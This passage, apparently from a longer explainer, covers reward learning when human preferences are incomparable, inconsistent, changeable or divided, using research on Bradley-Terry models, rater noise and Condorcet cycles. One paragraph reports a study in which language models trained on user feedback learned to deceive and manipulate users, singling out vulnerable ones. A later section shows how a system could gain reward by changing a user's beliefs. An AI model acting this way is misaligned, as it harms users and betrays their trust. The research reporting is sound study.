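| Medicine 9 minutes late | −9 | −9 |
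| Photograph knocked over | −5 | −15 |

A nine-minute delay ranks above a ten-minute delay in both columns, but each delay ranks above knocking over the photograph in only one column. This is the pattern in the small-improvement test. The late delivery becomes clearly better only when the delay falls below five minutes.

Now suppose the designer enters a single figure of 12 minutes. If sparing the photograph would delay the medicine by 10 minutes, the robot will spare it and deliver the medicine late. The manager does not consider this the worse outcome. Some theories of rational choice, including one that the economist Amartya Sen discusses, require only that an agent avoid choosing anything worse than an available alternative, and by that standard the robot has done nothing wrong. But, as with the guessed breakage penalty, it has no reason to tell the manager that the manager's own preferences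 did not settle the choice.

### Can an optimiser identify a hard choice?

Wang argues that no AI agent designed as an optimiser can identify incomparable options, and that this limitation applies to both usual ways of pursuing several objectives.

One approach is scalarisation, which combines the objectives into a single number. A self-driving car, for example, may score each possible path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and energy use, with weights that engineers set by running test scenarios. Any path then scores higher than, lower than or the same as any other, so the car can never find two paths incomparable.

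The other is to list the Pareto-optimal options. An option is Pareto-optimal if every available alternative that is better on one objective is worse on another. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in which researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies and compared their effects on deaths, transport distances and regional differences in access. They discarded the policies that were not Pareto-optimal and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

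Choosing between options on such a list can be easy. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. If cake is one of the objectives, both options are Pareto-optimal, because each is better in one respect. The list also doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equal ones. One shopper might be exactly indifferent between a basket of three apples and four oranges and a basket of one apple and seven oranges, while another might find them incomparable. Both baskets are Pareto-optimal for both shoppers, because each basket has more of one fruit and less of the other.

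The agent must also eventually choose one option from the list, so the list only postpones the problem. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that this choice requires a hidden weighting, an arbitrary pick or a human decision.

Another possible signal is policy entropy, a measure of how evenly an agent spreads its choices. Wang rejects this too, because an agent might divide its choices evenly between two equal options, or between two it knows too little about.

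Wang sketches a solution in which the agent has several reward models with slightly different weights. If one option scores highest under every model, the agent prefers it. If the models rank the options differently, the agent treats the choice as hard. Slightly improving one option would often not be enough to make the rankings agree, as the test requires. This suggests that the problem is relying on a single set of weights, since an agent built entirely from optimisers could still flag hard choices.

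The sketch has two problems. When there are only two objectives, models that weigh them differently can agree that two options are tied only if the options match on both objectives. The agent would therefore report a hard choice to the shopper who is indifferent between the baskets. Reward models can also disagree because of training errors, and an observer could not distinguish this from incomparability.

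An agent that could identify a hard choice might still be unable to resolve it. Sartre's student could reflect on what matters to him and come to prefer one option, instead of tossing a coin. Wang argues that no known AI system can revise its own objectives in a comparable way, since even self-modifying systems follow procedures that people designed. He leaves open whether anyone should build such a system, because an agent free to change its objectives might adopt harmful ones.

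### Language models that call a choice hard

Wang denies that a chatbot faces a hard choice itself, though he acknowledges that an advanced one, if asked about Sartre's student, may well call the choice hard and explain the reasons for each side. He argues that when a chatbot advises someone on whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona, it is predicting text about another person's decision, and the good food and sunshine are not its own objectives. He extends this argument to language models that take actions, because they work in the same underlying way.

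For a user, though, it may matter more whether the chatbot flags the right choices as hard than whether it experiences them as hard. A chatbot trained with a scalar reward can still flag them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward ranks responses, and one possible response is "neither option is better". If the people comparing responses prefer that one, it will receive the highest score. The reward then ranks all three responses ("fight", "stay" and "neither is better"), and the top response is that the two outcomes have no ranking. Wang's argument therefore applies most directly to agents such as the self-driving car, whose reward scores the outcomes themselves.

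Making such statements reliable is harder. Wang accepts that a model could in theory learn to predict which options people find incomparable, but he doubts that anyone could collect the data. Records of choices rarely show whether someone found two options incomparable, found them equal, or was unsure, and most people have never had to tell these apart.

Experiments on language models do not settle the question either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports near-perfect completeness for most of the models it tested, but also a bias towards options in certain positions when the options were nearly identical. On a measure of whether models treat identical options alike, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836 and Gemma 4 scored zero. A model that always picks an option will seem to have complete preferences, even if the order of the options decided its answer. *Multiple latent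 orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model has several rankings, which would fit incomparability better. A more direct check would be to use the small-improvement test to see whether models that call a choice hard still do so after one option gets slightly better.

### A cycle of ethical requirements

Sartre's student has no ranking because he is torn between two options. A ranking can also be impossible because a person's principles conflict. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) takes its examples from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius found several sets of plausible requirements where no ranking can satisfy every requirement in the set.

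One set has four requirements. In the version below, a welfare level of 100 means an excellent life, and levels 1 to 3 mean lives barely worth living.

| World | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 people at level 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 people at level 101 and 1 million at level 1 |
| 3 | 1,001,000 people at level 2 |
| 4 | 1,001,000 people at level 3 |

- **Dominance addition:** making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living does not make a world worse. So World 2 is at least as good as World 1.
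- **Inequality aversion:** if the badly off group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to share a level slightly above theirs. Assuming a million is enough, World 3 is at least as good as World 2.
- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two worlds have the same number of people, with perfect equality in one and everyone there better off than anyone in the other, that world is better. So World 4 is better than World 3.
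- **Quality:** some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Assuming World 1 is such a population, it is at least as good as World 4.

The four requirements say that World 4 is better than World 3, World 3 is at least as good as World 2, World 2 is at least as good as World 1, and World 1 is at least as good as World 4. A scalar reward cannot satisfy all four, because World 4 would have to score higher than itself. Eckersley notes that learning the reward from people doesn't remove the problem if the trained network still outputs a single number for each world.

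Eckersley's alternative is a partial order, which may leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. A requirement is "uncertainly satisfied" if the order doesn't rank the two worlds the requirement concerns, and so neither meets nor reverses it. He proved that at least two requirements must be left uncertain in this way.

Suppose only the quality requirement is uncertain, so that Worlds 1 and 4 are incomparable. The other three requirements still hold, and together they make World 4 better than World 1. The two worlds are therefore comparable, and the order violates the quality requirement instead of leaving it uncertain. The same happens with any of the four requirements, because the other three together always rank its two worlds the opposite way.

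Making two requirements uncertain is enough to remove the contradiction in this example. If both quality and inequality aversion are uncertain, World 2 is at least as good as World 1 and World 4 is better than World 3, but no ranking connects the two pairs.

Eckersley proved a similar result for an agent that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four requirements, so the probabilities of violating each requirement must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. For a cycle of n requirements, the bound is 1/n.

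The cycle does not prove that some populations are incomparable, because a person can reject one of the requirements instead. Some philosophers reject the quality requirement and accept that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a small population of excellent ones. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build any such answer into a high-stakes system while people disagree so widely about it.

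### What a reward model learns from forced choices

People comparing two responses for a reward model usually have to pick one, even if they find the two incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues worked out what these forced choices would look like.

Their evaluator is rational but has two utilities in mind. When she has to choose, she gives the first utility a weight w and the second a weight of 1 − w. The weight varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a beta distribution, a curve confined to numbers between 0 and 1. Its average is t, and a larger value of s makes it vary less. Write d₁ and d₂ for A's advantage over B on the two utilities. If s is large, the probability that she chooses A is approximately:

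P(A over B) ≈ Φ([t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / [τ·|d₁ − d₂|]), where τ = √(t(1 − t)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean. Take t = 0.6 and s = 24, which makes τ equal to 0.1, and suppose A is 1 point better on the first utility and 1 point worse on the second. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the denominator is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The probability is Φ(1), or about 84 per cent, because she chooses A whenever w is above 0.5, which is one standard deviation below its mean of 0.6.

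If A is 1 point better on both utilities, it is also 1 point better under every weighting of them, so she always chooses it.

A Bradley-Terry reward model would convert the 84 per cent into a score gap of about 1.7 in favour of A. It would record the same mild preference if she had a single utility and slightly unreliable judgement. The table shows what happens with other pairs.

| A's advantage on the two utilities | Weighted average advantage | Share choosing A | Score gap |
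|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 | 0.2 | 84% | 1.7 |
| +100 and −100 | 20 | 84% | 1.7 |
| +0.9 and −1.1 | 0.1 | 69% | 0.8 |
| +0.8 and −1.2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| +0.7 and −1.3 | −0.1 | 31% | −0.8 |
| +0.2 and +0.2 | 0.2 | 100% | No finite gap |

A large conflict between the two utilities (+100 and −100) produces the same score gap as a small one (+1 and −1). A slight advantage on both (+0.2 and +0.2) produces a larger gap than either conflict. The score gap therefore mixes how much better an option is with how much the two utilities conflict.

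In the middle rows, B improves on both utilities in steps of 0.1. The evaluator would find the options incomparable until B had improved by a full point and caught up with A on the first utility. But the score gap changes sign once B has improved by 0.2, so an agent trained on the scores would switch from always choosing A to always choosing B. That switching point comes entirely from her average weight of 0.6.

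If she endorsed the average weight of 0.6 on reflection, it would be reasonable to call it her true preference and to say that the reward model has correctly filtered out the noise. Benavoli and colleagues assume instead that she weighs the utilities only because someone has forced her to choose. We cannot tell from her choices alone which is true. As Wang points out, someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after thinking the choice over.

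Developers could let people answer that they cannot choose, but the result depends on how developers use that answer. Eckersley observed that existing systems treated such answers either as uninformative or as a sign that the options were about equally good. If developers record a tie, the reward model learns to give both options the same score. Any small improvement to one option would then decide the choice, even though the person who gave the answer would be as torn as before.

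## What if a person's judgements change with the context?

Sartre's student had no clear answer to give. Other people give a clear answer every time, but not always the same one. Suppose the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner values a cleaning run at +1 by day and at −3 at night, when the noise wakes her. Not cleaning is worth 0. The designer collects her scores without recording the time, and 80 per cent of them happen to come from daytime runs. A reward model with no other information will learn the average:

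0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = +0.2

Since +0.2 is more than 0, the robot will vacuum at night too.

The owner's scores were all accurate, and collecting more in the same way would only bring the estimate closer to +0.2. If fewer than 75 per cent of the scores came from daytime, the average would be negative and the robot would never vacuum. The robot's behaviour therefore depends on when the designer collected the data, although the owner's wishes don't. If the robot has as many chances to clean at night as by day, cleaning every time is worth −1 to her on average, while cleaning only by day is worth 0.5.

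Adding the missing context to the state solves this, as it did for the parcels of paper towels and blood samples. The robot can then earn +1 by day and −3 at night.

### Context that should not matter

The owner's scores vary for a reason she would stand by, so she is not being inconsistent. But if she gave the same daytime run +1 when the app called it a "deep clean" and −3 when the app called it an "extended run", she would probably withdraw one of the scores if someone showed her both. Adding the missing time of day to the state fixes the first problem, but adding the app's wording would make this one worse. Although her scores would be easier to predict, the robot could then earn more by calling every run a deep clean.

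Psychologists have documented many judgements that change for reasons people would not defend, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recount in *Position* (2026). In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which someone chooses A over B but gives B the higher value on a numerical scale. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied framing effects, in which people choose differently when told that a treatment has a "90% survival rate" than when told that it has a "10% mortality rate". Slovic later argued that people often have no complete ranking to report, and construct a preference from whatever seems relevant when asked.

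Tversky had also shown in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles form a cycle. When two gambles had nearly the same chance of winning, these people chose the one with the slightly larger prize. After several such steps, the chance of winning had dropped noticeably, and they preferred the first gamble to the last.

The data used to train reward models contain something similar to preference reversals. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that when people scored two responses separately, the results often conflicted with those from picking the better one. People treated the responses as equal in 40.8 per cent of cases when they scored them, but in only 30.9 per cent when they compared them directly.

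### How consistent are the people who rate chatbots?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgements in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses during conversations. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the other dataset, in which 100 people each rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum harm). Both datasets include cases where one person judged nearly the same thing twice, which is rare in preference data.

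To find these cases, Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures how close two prompts are in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Inconsistency rate of the median person | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Neither dataset gives a reliable rate of inconsistency. For PRISM, a robustness check in the paper's appendix uses the same similarity threshold but finds 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9 per cent. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in the table had identical responses. In the other 71, the person may have had a good reason to score the two responses differently.

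The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of requests. In four of those pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues considered one request more harmful than the other. The appendix's breakdown implies that in 106 observations, people correctly rated the more harmful request over 15 points higher, but the table still counts these observations as inconsistent.

The three pairs that differed only in wording are a better test. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of the 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. One person read two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and rated one 100 and the other 0.

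For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues took a closer look at 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the response and the chatbot were all identical. They sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real preference | 25 (57%) | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
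| Measurement artefact: the person misread the response or the task | 4 (9%) | A response that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to discard non-attitudes, find better ways to elicit constructed preferences, fix the task that produced the artefacts, and train on genuine preferences. They accept that a constructed preference can still be informative. If someone chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts, training on that as a weak preference for A may be reasonable.

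The classification relies on the researchers' own judgement. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, partly because they could not think of a plausible preference about such an exchange. Someone might have scored the greeting against the other responses in view, which would make the three scores less strange. And because the 44 cases were all inconsistent to begin with, the 57 per cent figure does not measure how many ratings in general are non-attitudes.

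### Does filtering change the labels?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent people changes the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6 per cent of the PluriHarms requests. Their measure of a person's inconsistency is a ratio:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within one harm theme / average variance of random sets of the same person's ratings, of the same size

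People with ratios below the median gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than people above it. To test how this affects small panels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five people per request and took the majority verdict, with 50 points as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 per cent) compared with panels drawn from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The published figure of 18.6 per cent is close to the total for both experiments (28 out of 150), so it probably overstates the effect of filtering.

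Filtering does not necessarily improve the verdicts, either. A person who rates every request about self-harm at 90, even one about how to prevent it, will have a low ratio on that theme. Removing people with high ratios also makes the labels stricter, so it changes the values the labels reflect as well as the noise in them. Li and colleagues aimed for 64 per cent of their requests to fall in the middle of their harm scale, where a small shift in ratings can easily change the verdict. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

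They also discuss other readings of their results. The simplest is that people weren't paying attention, but the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with the wording and the type of content. Another is that a statistical model with separate settings for each person could account for the noise. They reply that such a model would still not distinguish a weak preference from no preference. A third is that the errors average out in large datasets, which would not happen if the errors were mostly in one direction. They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are across preference data.

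The samples are small, with 44 cases in one analysis and seven pairs of requests in the other. A single researcher decided which request in each pair was worse. A follow-up survey had only 15 participants, about 13 per cent of whom gave scores at least 15 points apart to requests with the same meaning. The evidence is enough to show that some ratings do not record a stable preference, but not to estimate how many.

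A developer could check a dataset cheaply by showing people some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For a project with 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5 per cent would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### What people expect of the agent

People may also judge the same behaviour differently depending on what they think the agent can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road well away from it. Someone who trusts the car will prefer a clip of it driving safely along the cliff, because it arrives sooner, but someone who doubts the car could do this reliably will prefer the longer road.

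Either person could be right, because the best label depends on how well the agent will perform after training, which nobody knows at the time of labelling. If a risky action leads to either a win or an equally large loss, and a safe action is worth 0, the risky action is better only if the agent will go on to win more than half the time.

Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with cliffs, where some agents moved at random part of the time. An agent with full control earned an average return of 7.92 when the simulated labeller knew it had full control, and 3.47 when the labeller thought it chose at random half the time. An agent that did choose at random half the time earned −8.45 when the labeller assumed full control, and −7.36 when the labeller knew the true rate. But an agent that chose at random a tenth of the time earned more when the labeller assumed full control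 (3.11) than when the labeller knew the true rate (1.47).

They also ran an experiment in which three groups of 46 people judged pairs of driving clips. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched no video. Each pair contained a faster clip and a more cautious one, and all the driving was legal. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers with extremely high reported confidence.

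The agent's ability, unlike the app's wording, should affect people's judgements. But that ability changes during training, so a label that was right when the agent was a clumsy driver may be wrong once it is a skilled one. Dandekar and colleagues recommend regularly showing people a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour. Choosing examples that hide its failures would manipulate the labels.

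### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

Some differences matter a great deal but are difficult to notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a comparison like this:

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (true value of A − true value of B)

Here η (eta) stands for habits such as favouring the first option on the screen, and β (beta) for how much attention the person pays to the difference. If β is close to 0, the person chooses each option about half the time, however large the true difference is. The person may have missed a difference between the options, or the options may be incomparable, but under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split means they have equal value.

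If β is the same for every pair and η is 0, limited attention does no harm, because it only shrinks all the score gaps by the same factor. Problems arise when some differences are easier to see than others. Suppose one person repeatedly chooses between three responses whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C have the same layout, so their differences are easy to see, while comparing either of them with A takes careful reading. The table gives the results for one version of an example by Xing, with η at 0.

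| Choice | True gap | β | Log odds | Actual share | Share the Bradley-Terry model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |

The person chooses the better response most of the time in every pair. Yet with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 1.0 for A, 1.1 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because the person chooses B over C so often. An agent trained on these scores would produce responses like B.

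Xing gives a test for whether any set of scores could fit such choices exactly. In the Bradley-Terry model, each log odds is a difference between two scores, so going round a cycle from A to B to C and back to A must give a total of zero:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0

Xing proved that an exact fit exists if and only if every cycle adds up to zero. In the example, the total is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, so no scalar fits. Scores can pass this test and still be wrong. For instance, a steady bias towards concise answers can pass it and put the wrong response first.

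More labels will not solve the problem. When attention is low, the information in each label is proportional to β², so halving the attention means that the developer needs about four times as many labels to tell which response is better, and at β = 0 no number of labels is enough. Choices alone also cannot distinguish a small difference between responses from a large one that people overlook. Giving people more time or better tools could help, and Xing suggests that response times may contain some of the missing information.

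Xing applied the test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5 per cent expected by chance (p = 0.008). But the votes came from many people and many prompts, and pooling them can create cycles even when each person is consistent. Xing therefore does not claim that limited attention caused the cycles. A direct test would need one person to compare the same options many times.

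### When people are still learning what they like

A person's choices can also change because they are still finding out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many film genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who assumes the early choices reflect settled tastes will conclude that this person likes all of them.

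Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do well by predicting that the person's latest choice is the best one. But they proved that no method is guaranteed to recover how strongly the person prefers thrillers to comedies, because people with very different strengths of preference could settle on the same choice. An observer can recover the strengths under a stricter assumption about how people choose, similar to the Bradley-Terry model, if people's estimates of what they like also become accurate over time.

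### Preferences that the agent changes

The recommendation system can discover the film viewer's existing tastes, but a system may also change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people who talked to an AI every day for 28 days. The share who preferred an AI to a person for discussing personal matters rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned personal topics, and fell from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent among those assigned other topics.

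Other changes are brief. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a conversation with a language model shifted people's value priorities even though it contained no mention of values and no argument for any position. The shift was strongest just after the conversation and had weakened by the next task. A developer who asks for a rating as soon as a conversation ends may therefore be measuring priorities that the conversation has just altered.

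A reward based on people's approval can encourage a system to change them, though neither study above involved training a system to do so. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well towards everyone else.

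Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show why such behaviour can be optimal. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which will turn him into a believer. Bob now rates this at −100 a time, but once he believes the theories he will rate it at +100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the total for showing him conspiracy theories three times depends on when he makes the judgement:

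| Whose judgement counts | Total for three times |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob's at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = +300 |
| Bob's at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks come closest to using Bob's judgement at each moment, while reinforcement learning from human feedback comes closest to using his judgement at the end, because people rate a response after reading it. In both cases, the system can raise its reward by changing Bob's judgement.

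Using Bob's initial judgement can trap him, even though it seems safer. If he already believes the theories when the designer learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep him believing them, and to convert him back if he changes his mind. This approach can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves only his original ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one.

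Adding the time of day to the state solved the problem for the vacuum cleaner, but adding Bob's beliefs does not solve it here. The owner's daytime and night-time judgements are about different runs, so the robot can satisfy both. Bob's two judgements are about the same conspiracy theories, and they conflict over which version of Bob the system should bring about. Recording his beliefs at every step does not determine which version should count.

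Making the system plan less far ahead is not enough either. If Bob's judgement at each moment counts, showing him conspiracy theories is only worthwhile for a system that plans at least three steps ahead, so a system that plans one step ahead would not do it. But that system might fill his screen with clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses his trust later. A system that plans further ahead would take that loss into account, but it could also benefit from slower forms of influence.

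### What is left to optimise?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including the three in the table, and find problems with all of them. One judges outcomes by the preferences Bob would have had without the system, and another forbids the system to change how his preferences would naturally develop. Neither allows for a tutor or therapist who helps people develop better preferences than they would have reached alone. Another option is to choose one set of preferences as the correct one, such as those Bob would have without his biases, but someone has to decide which set that is.

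Their most cautious proposal is to allow only policies that every version of Bob considers at least as good as doing nothing. If Bob would want accurate weather forecasts whatever he believed about conspiracies, the system could safely provide them. In the case of the conspiracy theories, only doing nothing meets this standard. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that this rule would often lead to inaction in practice, and that influencing people's preferences is unavoidable and not always bad.

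Kanwal and Tran instead propose maximising an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how the system may change them. One limit concerns conflict between the person's short-term wants and long-term values. Another requires that the person not look back at the end and wish the system had acted differently. They sketch each limit as a cost that must stay below a threshold. Someone still has to choose the thresholds and estimate well-being from imperfect evidence.

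The requirement about looking back has the same weakness as Bob's judgement at the end, because once he believes the conspiracy theories, he will be glad that the system showed them to him. The system would need other limits, on manipulation and false beliefs, to protect him. A scalar reward can still guide the system's choices within those limits, but Bob's approval cannot determine where to set them if the system can change what he approves of.

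Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive best policy when preferences change. They find it somewhat encouraging that people help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without having solved this problem, and suggest that AI systems might aim for similarly acceptable compromises.

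## What if the people judging disagree?

Bob disagreed with his later self. Most reward models learn from many people, who can disagree with one another even if none of them ever changes their mind. Suppose three evaluators rank responses A, B and C:

| Evaluator | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Evaluators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, evaluators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and evaluators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a Condorcet cycle, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in the eighteenth century.

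Each evaluator here is consistent. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so consistent evaluators cannot produce a cycle in which every majority is above two thirds. The nurses' cycle had majorities of 75 per cent, so if the same nurses judged every pair, at least a quarter of them had circular preferences of their own.

As with the nurses' votes, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C the same score if the developer compares every pair equally often. If the developer compares only A with B and B with C, the fit looks much better, with A scoring 0.7 above B and B scoring 0.7 above C. The model then predicts that 80 per cent of people prefer A to C, but two thirds prefer C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar case to show that the winning response can depend on which comparisons are in the dataset.

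### How common are cycles?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that a reward give the higher score to whichever of two responses a majority prefers. The size of the gap between the scores doesn't matter. They proved that, if no pair is tied, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. A cycle rules it out, as it did for the nurses. Without a cycle, some response beats all the others, so the designer can give it the top score, set it aside, and repeat the process with the rest.

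They then asked how likely a cycle is under the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. Each person picks a favourite at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. For n responses and at least three evaluators, with the weights kept within fixed limits, Liu and colleagues proved that:

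P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of evaluators and the range of the weights. A cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

This result is mostly about small panels. In the Luce model, each response has a weight, and the chance that a person ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. In a large enough population with unequal weights, the response with the larger weight always wins the majority, so there are no cycles and a scalar fits perfectly. The theorem gets cycles because it keeps the number of evaluators fixed while the number of responses grows. With only three evaluators, some majorities will arise by chance, and among thousands of responses some of these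 will form a cycle.

A cycle may also be harmless. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth to each of them, so a reward can still put the fourth first. Such a response is called a Condorcet winner. Under the Luce model, a Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely as n grows, though more slowly. With three evaluators, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

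Real rates of disagreement are hard to measure because many preference datasets have only one person's label for each pair. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having five professional designers rank the same four AI-generated images for each prompt. They repeated this for nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, with 80 prompts for each. They also drew samples of the same size from three older datasets.

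| Five people ranking four options | Share of cases with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Photo-style AI images | 6.0% |
| Graphic designs, depending on the criterion | 6% to 15% |
| Types of sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

These rates are compatible with the theorem. If about one in ten groups of four responses contains a cycle, a set of several hundred responses will almost certainly contain one. Some of the measured cycles are probably due to chance, since each panel had only five people.

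Zhu and colleagues take the low rates as evidence that the designers shared a weak common taste and did not belong to opposing factions. The rates cannot establish this, because a sharply divided panel can also produce no cycles. If three designers rank the images in one order and the other two rank them in reverse, the three win every comparison and no cycle appears.

Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, which averaged five candidates and about 71,000 voters. Only 74 per cent of 22,309 online polls had one. The polls that did averaged nine options and 33 ballots, which is closer to reward modelling, where there are many possible responses and few evaluators. Ties, as well as cycles, can prevent a winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports that only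 37 per cent of its city rankings had a strict winner, but another 28 per cent had a city that tied with some rivals and lost to none.

One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

A reward model can also hide a cycle by treating different responses as the same. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's misfit into a part caused by this merging and a part caused by disagreements that no set of scores could fit. As the network distinguishes more responses, the first part shrinks and the second tends to grow. In experiments with jokes and sushi, the total misfit was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone cannot explain that minimum,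 because a more detailed network could always reproduce the coarser scores.

### When a score exists but misleads

With only two options there can be no cycle, yet the score can still point the wrong way. Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer B:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 2.0 |

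B has the higher average. But if everyone picks their favourite, 60 per cent of the labels favour A, so A's Bradley-Terry score is about 0.4 higher than B's. That gap would be the same if the minority valued B at 500.

People's mistakes can reveal some of the missing information about how strongly they prefer one option. If each person's choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula with their own utilities, the majority would pick A only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority would almost always pick B. A's share of the labels would fall to 44 per cent, and B would get the higher score. But this doesn't always correct the ranking. If the majority valued A at 3, A would win 57 per cent of the labels and get the higher score, even though its average utility would be 1.8 and B's would be 2.0.

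*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to advise American high-school students on college admissions, and asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users are well off and would rather see something else. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a small inconvenience but may deprive poorer students of their best chance of affording college.

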